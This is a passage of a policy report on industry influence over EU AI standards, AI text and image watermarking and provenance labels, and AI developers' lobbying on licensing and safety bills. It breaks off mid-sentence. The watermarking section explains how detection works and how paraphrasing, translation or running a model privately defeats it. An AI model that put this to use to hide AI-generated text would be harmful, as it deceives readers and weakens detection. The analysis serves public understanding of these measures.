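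The membership fee is a small part of what participation takes. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part in meetings and collecting feedback is a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. The EU pays grants averaging about €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, but that money covers their work on all standards, not only AI.

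Outsiders see little of this work. CEN and CENELEC share working documents and minutes only with participants and don't publish a list of members. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) refers readers who want project details to their national body. Drafts become available at the enquiry stage, though not always for free. DIN listed the German edition of one draft at €149.80 and up.

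Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the committee's code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. The Commission quotes the full sentence, which forbids this only when someone uses information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, and only without the other person's consent. Still, one participant believed the rules prevented even a discussion of who sits on the committee. The internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so the Commission says it doesn't know who their employers are.

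### Counting the members

There is no public list of JTC21 participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom others' posts clearly described as taking part, plus a few from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it had identified by January 2025, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society.

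The group says its list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of members at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, at least 57 were missing from the list. The corporate share would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did.

A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a good reason to advertise a seat on the committee, while a civil servant has hardly any. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore seems too confident when it says it sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online.

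The Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part in writing the standards. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. It based the second account on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025.

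Consultants could explain much of the difference. Without them, companies employed only 38% of the people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list. If most consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, the committee would have a corporate majority on that list and a corporate minority in the survey. Consultants are the hardest members to classify because they don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. The survey results are on the internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or how the survey classified consultants.

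The national committees matter more for the votes, and three of them publish lists of their members. These figures come from *Bias baked in* and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

| Committee | Corporate interests | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| France | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| Britain | 50% | about 20% | 2% |
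| Netherlands | 58% | not given | not given |

Britain still takes part despite leaving the EU. These shares may be normal for standards work, since a 2004 study found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants in ISO, the international standards body.

The count alone doesn't show that large American technology companies dominate. More than half of the company employees on the list worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, and civil society had roughly as many people on the list. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four employees each.

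### What members say about influence

A head count gives equal weight to members who write the text and members who never attend. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, the employers of the few who write matter far more than the makeup of the full membership.

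Another expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands and voice similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described on the record how an expert from one country defended a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company. A working group decides by consensus, so several employees of one company can make its view look widely shared.

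Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, explained how companies can shape a text before any discussion. Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. The closer the standard ends up to that policy, the less the company has to change. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues much the same about US legislation.

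Microsoft employees regularly lead the German, British and Irish delegations. They can't depart from the national position, but one committee member said that how they present it matters: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, chose the ten or more people it interviewed, many of them anonymous. The interviewees agree on how influence works, but their accounts can't show how often it changes a standard.

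Small businesses, trade unions and civil society groups also help shape the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads the inclusiveness group. Civil society members told the same interviewers that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says its experts contributed to the quality management standard from the start and that the standard will give consumers stronger safeguards.

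### One requirement in three texts

Quality management is the best place to look for influence on the standards' wording, because the law, the international standard and the European standard are all final. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. According to one expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies and the United States pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for this purpose.

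Companies had a legitimate reason to want a single international standard. Following one standard instead of several lowers costs for a business that sells in many countries, and for its customers. The benefit is smaller for a company that sells only in Europe.

The British standards body BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with the international standard:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
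|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the company's processes, with controls it can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of the system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing |
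| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

BSI's slides describe the new European standard as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. BSI sells standards, so it gains if companies buy both. But the Commission, which sells neither, also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act.

The Commission's main objection was to the definition of "risk", which in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation but in the AI Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a company finds that its software ranks older job applicants below equally qualified younger ones, the risk under the ISO definition is a lawsuit or lost customers, which the company could weigh against the cost of fixing the software. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if nobody sues. The expert on both committees said the international definition would have let companies balance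 profit against human rights, and that nobody had challenged it until JTC 21 had to use it for a law.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, following the international standard only where it fitted the Act. This produced EN 18286, which BSI presents as a map of Article 17. The companies therefore lost the main argument, even though a Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then served as JTC 21's editor on the same subject.

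The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies caused such delays on purpose because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. None offered proof, and a delay would also hurt any company that wanted a standard to follow.

The Commission's power to refuse a reference in the Official Journal probably decided the outcome, because a standard based on the wrong idea of risk would not have given companies the legal benefit they wanted. That power works best where the law is explicit. The Commission says it can't interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements, and if the law requires only "acceptable" risk, the Commission has much less to judge a draft against. The standard on risk management will therefore be a harder test of this power than EN 18286.

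Leaked papers showed who requested some of the changes to the code of practice. But JTC 21's working documents remain confidential, so nobody outside the committee can trace individual sentences of EN 18286 to the members who proposed them.

Winning the argument over a standard's wording may also protect people less than it seems. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that standards tend to prescribe processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every required step to detect bias in its data and still sells a system that discriminates.

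### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission had not made the process transparent or balanced. EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the group argued that the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and working documents, and the names of consultants' clients.

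European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor these bodies' work in detail.

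In its reply, the Commission accepted that duty. It said that about a dozen officials had read all the draft AI standards in a February 2025 review and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. It refused to release the drafting papers, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal refers to it and that earlier disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

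CEN and CENELEC said in an answer attached to the Commission's that they had done more than usual to inform the public. They pointed to the open enquiry stage, a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

The commercial argument makes sense for draft texts, because the national bodies earn money by selling standards. It is much weaker for a list of members' employers, because publishing the list wouldn't replace sales of a standard. The Commission also warned that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies from JTC 21. But the complaint's specific requests were for disclosure and better balance, and a committee can require disclosure without excluding anyone, as the memory chip committee in the Rambus case did with patents.

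In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public could also see minutes and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether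 companies have too much influence inside JTC 21. The committee's membership list remains unpublished.

### Speeding up the work

By October 2025, serious delays had led CEN and CENELEC to change their procedure. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

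CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. But the change weakens those four organisations' influence more than a large company's. They have no vote, so they influence a text at the enquiry stage mainly through comments, and under the new procedure a good comment might not change the text until after the first version had legal effect. A company active in several national committees can still ask them to oppose the draft. Limiting the group to experts who were already active also favoured those who could afford to take part from the beginning.

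EN 18286, which covers one of the ten subjects, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*), and its Official Journal reference took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which gives the two bodies about a year beyond that target before companies need the rest.

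### Should the Commission write them instead?

The AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use this power more widely. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their two-track proposal. Standards bodies would keep the work when the aim is mainly to make products compatible or guarantee a minimum level of health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting when the interests of the people affected conflict with those of the provider, or when protecting them is politically contested.

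The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, but that it might publish guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment.

The Commission defends leaving the drafting to JTC 21 on grounds of expertise. It argues that turning a legal requirement into a test takes people who know how the systems work, and most of them work in industry. Private companies are also the main users of the standards, and a requirement that engineers cannot meet does not protect anyone. The Commission adds that far more civil society experts sit on this committee than on the committees for other safety laws.

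Yeung and Shaw worry that well-resourced companies can use the standard-setting process to serve their own commercial interests, and technical expertise doesn't resolve this concern. An engineer at a recruitment software company can say how accurately a test measures bias, but how much bias the law should tolerate is a separate question, and the engineer's employer has money at stake in the answer.

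Having the Commission write common specifications wouldn't necessarily reduce industry's influence. The Commission organised the drafting of the code of practice, and model developers still had better access than other participants. The Commission would also need more staff, since writing standards takes much more work than reviewing them. Common specifications would help mainly if the Commission published the drafts and comments and named the commenters' employers, and it could ask CEN and CENELEC to do much of that now.

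The two tracks would also be hard to separate. A standard on record-keeping can affect people's rights as well as compatibility, for example by setting how long a company must keep the logs that a rejected job applicant would need to prove discrimination. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that their proposal still needs criteria for choosing the track. One option is to divide the work within a subject, so that the Commission sets the limits, such as how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable, and JTC 21 works out how to measure that difference.

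## Content labels and watermarks

Anyone can test content labels by generating an AI image, posting it online and looking for the label, whereas outsiders can't see who proposed a sentence in a European AI standard. When journalists ran this test in 2025 and 2026, platforms that had promised to label such images left most of them unlabelled.

### Signed records

One way to mark a file is to attach a record of where it came from. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. It works in three steps:

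1. The tool that creates an image writes a record naming itself and what it did. Later tools can add their edits.
2. The tool signs the record, together with a digital fingerprint of the image, with a private key, as a chip does in a location check.
3. Anyone's software can check the signature. If someone has altered the image or the record, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file, but not that the picture is truthful, since a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. A missing record shows nothing, because a screenshot, a format change or an ordinary upload can remove the record.

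### Watermarks

A watermark puts the signal in the content itself. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in an image's pixels, which can survive a screenshot. For text, SynthID puts the signal in the model's choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the model draws several candidates for the next word and that each gets a score based on a secret key and the preceding words. The model then chooses among the candidates in rounds that favour higher scores. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and averages them.

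Suppose, as a simplification, that every word scores 0 or 1 with equal chance. An unwatermarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 ones, and a detector that flagged texts with 117 or more would wrongly flag only about 1% of such texts. If the watermark raised the share of ones to 58%, a watermarked text would contain 116 on average, so the detector would catch slightly under half of them. With 400 words, the threshold that wrongly flags about 1% of unwatermarked texts is 224 and a watermarked text averages 232 ones, so the detector would catch about four-fifths.

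The signal also depends on the model having a choice of words. Computer code and short factual answers leave little choice, so they carry little signal. Rewording or translating a text removes most of the signal.

A detected watermark shows that a text probably passed through one company's model, but not that the model wrote it. An essay that a student wrote and a chatbot corrected may also carry the mark. Detectors also flag some unmarked text by mistake. If 100 of 1,000 essays carry the mark, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 95 essays correctly and 9 wrongly, so about one in twelve flagged essays will be a false alarm.

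### What OpenAI promoted and what it held back

In May 2024 OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) promoted signed records as something people "cannot easily fake or alter", but acknowledged that people could remove them. OpenAI was already adding these records to its images.

Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also had a watermark for text and had not released it. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), staff had discussed the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about one. Willison (2024) quotes the survey figures from the Journal's article. In April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. However, 69% of ChatGPT users believed the technology would lead to false accusations,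 and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

According to a passage of the article quoted on the blog ayjay (2024), employees had wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and "their desire to attract and retain users". OpenAI's public explanation, added to its May post on the day of the report, did not mention losing users. It gave these reasons:

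- Images and audio were a higher priority because they carried more risk.
- People could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it.
- It could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.
- Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them across a large volume of text.

These are real problems, and users shared the worry about false accusations. But Google faced the same technical limits and added its text watermark to its Gemini chatbot the same year. So the limits didn't force OpenAI's decision, although a company could reasonably weigh them differently.

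The survey also suggests that OpenAI might change its mind if a rule applied to every company. If OpenAI feared losing users to unmarked rivals, such a rule would remove the problem, much as safety floors for both companies do in Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text. InfoQ (2026) reports that this applies across Anthropic's products, including access through other companies' clouds. Users could not switch the watermark off, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to press reports that Nemecek and colleagues cite.

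OpenAI followed on 5 October, but only where the law required it. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the step as a response to the EU AI Act. Eligible ChatGPT text in the EU would carry a watermark within weeks, while business customers using OpenAI's models through its API could choose it anywhere, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT text outside the EU stays unmarked by default.

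By then OpenAI's two main rivals were marking text worldwide, so fear of losing users to rivals with unmarked text can't fully explain why OpenAI limited marking to the EU. Leaving text unmarked elsewhere might now win OpenAI some of the users who objected to Anthropic's decision. OpenAI says a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use", which is also plausible. Anthropic deserves some credit for going further than the EU rule required and apparently losing customers as a result.

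### How well text watermarks work

OpenAI named its watermark textGrain and published detection rates for it. Nemecek and colleagues could not test any company's live system, so they ran Google's published SynthID code on two models that anyone can download. They compared answers to 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark. In each test below, the detector was set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked text. Text length is measured in tokens, the words or word fragments a model produces, and 200 tokens is about 150 words.

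| Test | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test of textGrain, psychology text | about 80% caught | about 95% caught |
| SynthID on Google's Gemma model | 39% | 59% |
| SynthID on Meta's Llama model | 39% | 56% |

The gap doesn't prove that textGrain is better. The texts differed, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple averaging detector, although Google also distributes a trained one. OpenAI said textGrain matched or beat SynthID in its own comparisons but gave no figures.

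OpenAI also reported unfavourable results. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, and changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. In 2024 OpenAI had called its earlier method effective against local changes such as paraphrasing. Disclosing the 17% makes the other figures more credible, though it also supports OpenAI's case for moving slowly.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyzes the design mathematically. Entropy measures how open the model's choice of next word is. Eight equally likely words give 3 bits, and a single possible word gives none. textGrain limits the watermark to a set share of that entropy, such as one-third, or 1 of the 3 bits, and leaves the rest to ordinary chance. A smaller share keeps the model's answers more varied, which users want, but reduces the detectability that the law requires.

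Watermarks did little harm to generated code in tests by Nemecek and colleagues, though many users had feared they would spoil it. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's code passed its tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a small but measurable loss. The harm was slight largely because the watermark was weak. Given one marked and one unmarked sample, the detector would score the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

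None of this settles how Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT behave. Anthropic says its watermark has no practical effect on quality and contains nothing that identifies a user. Google reported no difference in user feedback across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, but ran that test itself. Outsiders checked Anthropic's claim that it inserts no hidden characters and found none. They cannot check whether the watermark identifies users, because a company could secretly give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues found no evidence that Anthropic does this, but Anthropic cannot prove that it doesn't without letting someone audit its keys.

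### What happens to labels on platforms

A signed record helps readers only if the platform keeps it, reads it and shows a label. In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said it was important to help people know when AI had made a realistic image. The news site Indicator tested such promises in October 2025 by publishing 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools.

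Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram, the only platform that had not improved, labelled 15 of 105 images. These results probably overstate how often platforms label AI content in general, because the test used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output.

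Meta appeared not to add C2PA records to images from its own generator, although it sits on the C2PA steering committee. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on the standard, told Indicator that labels can also be missing because some of the many platforms that read the records use them only internally. The cryptography can therefore work as described while users see no label. Posting an image can reveal this problem because it tests every step, while a company's tests of its own component would miss it.

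Signed records are also rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), a running count by a news-industry standards body, found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Most of the images may never have had one, so the count doesn't measure how often platforms remove them.

### From company practice to law

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026, and that it first applies to companies whose publicly available generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users. According to Compliance Week, these companies must offer a detection tool and put machine-readable and, in many cases, visible disclosures in images, video and audio. Duties for large online platforms and device makers follow in 2027 and 2028.

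The EU AI Act's Article 50 also covers text. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, where technically feasible, and requires those who publish deepfakes to label them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with four more months for existing systems to comply. A voluntary code gives the details, as one does for general-purpose models. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

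It is hard to tell how much companies influenced these rules. The California Senate elections committee's website holds a copy of OpenAI's May 2024 post promoting C2PA, which shows that the company's case reached the legislature but not that it changed the Act. California's influence on the EU rules is clearer. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California State Senate, 2026) reports that the chairs of the EU group that worked on marking said the California law had played an "instrumental role" in their rules.

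OpenAI endorsed the EU code and said it had contributed to the drafting. It calls its own combination of signed records and watermarks "multi-layered", and Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) uses almost the same word for the code's approach. But the draft appeared in December 2025, and OpenAI added SynthID to its images only in May 2026. OpenAI may therefore have been following the drafters on this point, or both may have seen that each method makes up for a weakness in the other.

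The code exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to United Nations University. An exemption makes statistical sense because short passages carry too little signal, and it also spares vendors a duty they would often fail to meet. But many fake reviews and social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so the exemption leaves the public less protected against short deceptive texts.

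### Who gains, and who runs the detectors

C2PA is an open standard, so a company doesn't have to buy it from a competitor. Requiring signed records would still favor Adobe and OpenAI, which already produce them, over a newcomer that has to build the system and earn recognition as a trusted signer. California's threshold of one million users exempts the smallest newcomers.

Google has released SynthID's text version as free, open-source code, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reports, and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain. OpenAI uses SynthID's image version, however, through a partnership with Google, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) doesn't give the terms. If officials came to treat SynthID as the expected image watermark, Google would gain influence over how its rivals comply.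 Companies still have alternatives, since Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

A text watermark rule also favours companies that run their models on their own servers. Software adds the watermark as the model picks each word, so someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave the watermark out. OpenAI and Anthropic can guarantee watermarks in their chatbots' text, but a developer that gives its models away cannot guarantee that users will keep the watermark.

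Companies mostly run the detectors for their own content. EBU Spotlight (2026) lists public tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, and mentions a Reuters test in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, journalists and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies just after the August deadline. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

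OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic has promised a public detector. A teacher who wanted to check an essay would have to ask each developer separately, and a student who disputed the result would have to rely on the company that produced it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that other designs let anyone check a watermark with a public key without being able to forge one, so vendors' control of detection is not technically necessary.

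Nvidia has a different interest. It offers broadcasters and news agencies a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI in video without relying on a watermark, so the product becomes more useful when other companies' labels fail.

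## Licensing, outside testing and slowdowns proposed by AI developers

OpenAI watermarked ChatGPT's text only where EU law required it, while Anthropic watermarked its own models' text everywhere. AI developers have also asked governments for much heavier rules, including licences, compulsory outside tests and a legal limit on how fast AI may improve. These requests are weaker evidence of how serious the developers were than what they did later, when a legislature took up one of the ideas or when they could have followed it without a law.

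### The 2023 calls for licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also asked for safety tests and for audits by independent experts. He said the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download.

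Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Officials could enforce safety rules more easily at a few licensed sites. But Microsoft already owned many such data centres, and a smaller cloud company would have needed a licence to compete with it.

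Other large companies objected. At the same hearing IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, and in September IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly opposed licensing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying". In December 2023 IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 organisations that promotes open development.

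All these positions suited the companies that took them. Meta gave its Llama models away and could not have controlled what people did with them, so a licence that required such control would have hurt it more than it hurt OpenAI. IBM sold business services built on many companies' models, including open ones. The positions companies took in the 2023 debate therefore can't show whether they acted from conviction or commercial interest. That September, two senators proposed a licensing body in an outline for a law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke in favour of the outline, but Congress never voted on it.

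### SB 1047

In 2024, AI developers responded to a detailed California bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as costly adaptations of those models. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

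In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers dropped a planned state regulator for such models and limited lawsuits over inadequate safety plans in cases where no harm had yet occurred. In August, lawmakers adopted much of what Anthropic had asked for. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. The amendments reduced Anthropic's own legal exposure, but they also made the bill easier to pass.

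OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should handle such risks, which was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, and the bill included the outside audits that Altman had asked for. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman: "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

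Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta's main argument was that a developer can't control what others do with a model after they download it, so liability would discourage open releases. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have covered models made by his company, xAI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Lawmakers had exempted small developers partly to avoid entrenching large ones, and that exemption became a reason for the veto.

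### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

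Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying the law would formalise what leading developers already did. The law therefore added little to Anthropic's costs, which fits the former congressional staffer's description of companies that want the law to require their existing practice. It can't have added much to the costs of Google, OpenAI and Meta either, since they had also published safety frameworks. The law more plausibly benefits Anthropic by stopping rivals from dropping those practices when competition gets harder.

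In August 2025 OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have spared companies duplicate paperwork but also let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty. The final law lets companies follow equivalent federal rules instead, but only for incident reporting. Meta did not endorse the bill but called the signed law a positive step.

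New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had taken no position on the bill, but he called it too broad and warned about fines on smaller companies. Bores answered that the bill didn't apply to smaller companies, which was largely right, because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

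Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after its sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on risky releases. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. OpenAI had opposed the strictest of these bills but accepted the two weaker laws. Anthropic supported or welcomed all three, but each in a milder form than lawmakers first proposed.

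### Overriding state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership. In May the House of Representatives voted to ban states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

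A year later Anthropic was also asking for pre-emption, but in return for a federal safety law. Amodei announced the company's legislative proposal in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic then circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft represented proposals the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026).

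Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Like Anthropic's bill, it required outside evaluators and overrode California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's version weaker in two main respects. Its evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any standards to meet, and the government would have found it much harder to block a dangerous model.

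To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

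Hashim acknowledges that Anthropic's draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape their developer's control. Anthropic may also have wanted the court requirement for a reason unrelated to competitors. The Trump administration had already acted against Anthropic, and Hashim reads the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself. That motive is understandable, but a requirement that protected Anthropic's models from being blocked for political reasons would also make it hard to block a rival's model, even when there was a good reason to.

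After several days of criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise the wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei proposed something much stricter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts. Parekh (2026) and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe them:

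- **Risk assessments:** a developer would have to assess a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, whenever it began training it or using it internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
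- **A speed limit:** a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. This addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster and faster.
- **Capability thresholds:** an agency would stop a developer from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

Parekh calls the power to block training and the capability thresholds, taken together, something close to a licence to train. That would bring the debate back to what Altman asked for in 2023. The plan also departs from Anthropic's own draft of six weeks earlier:

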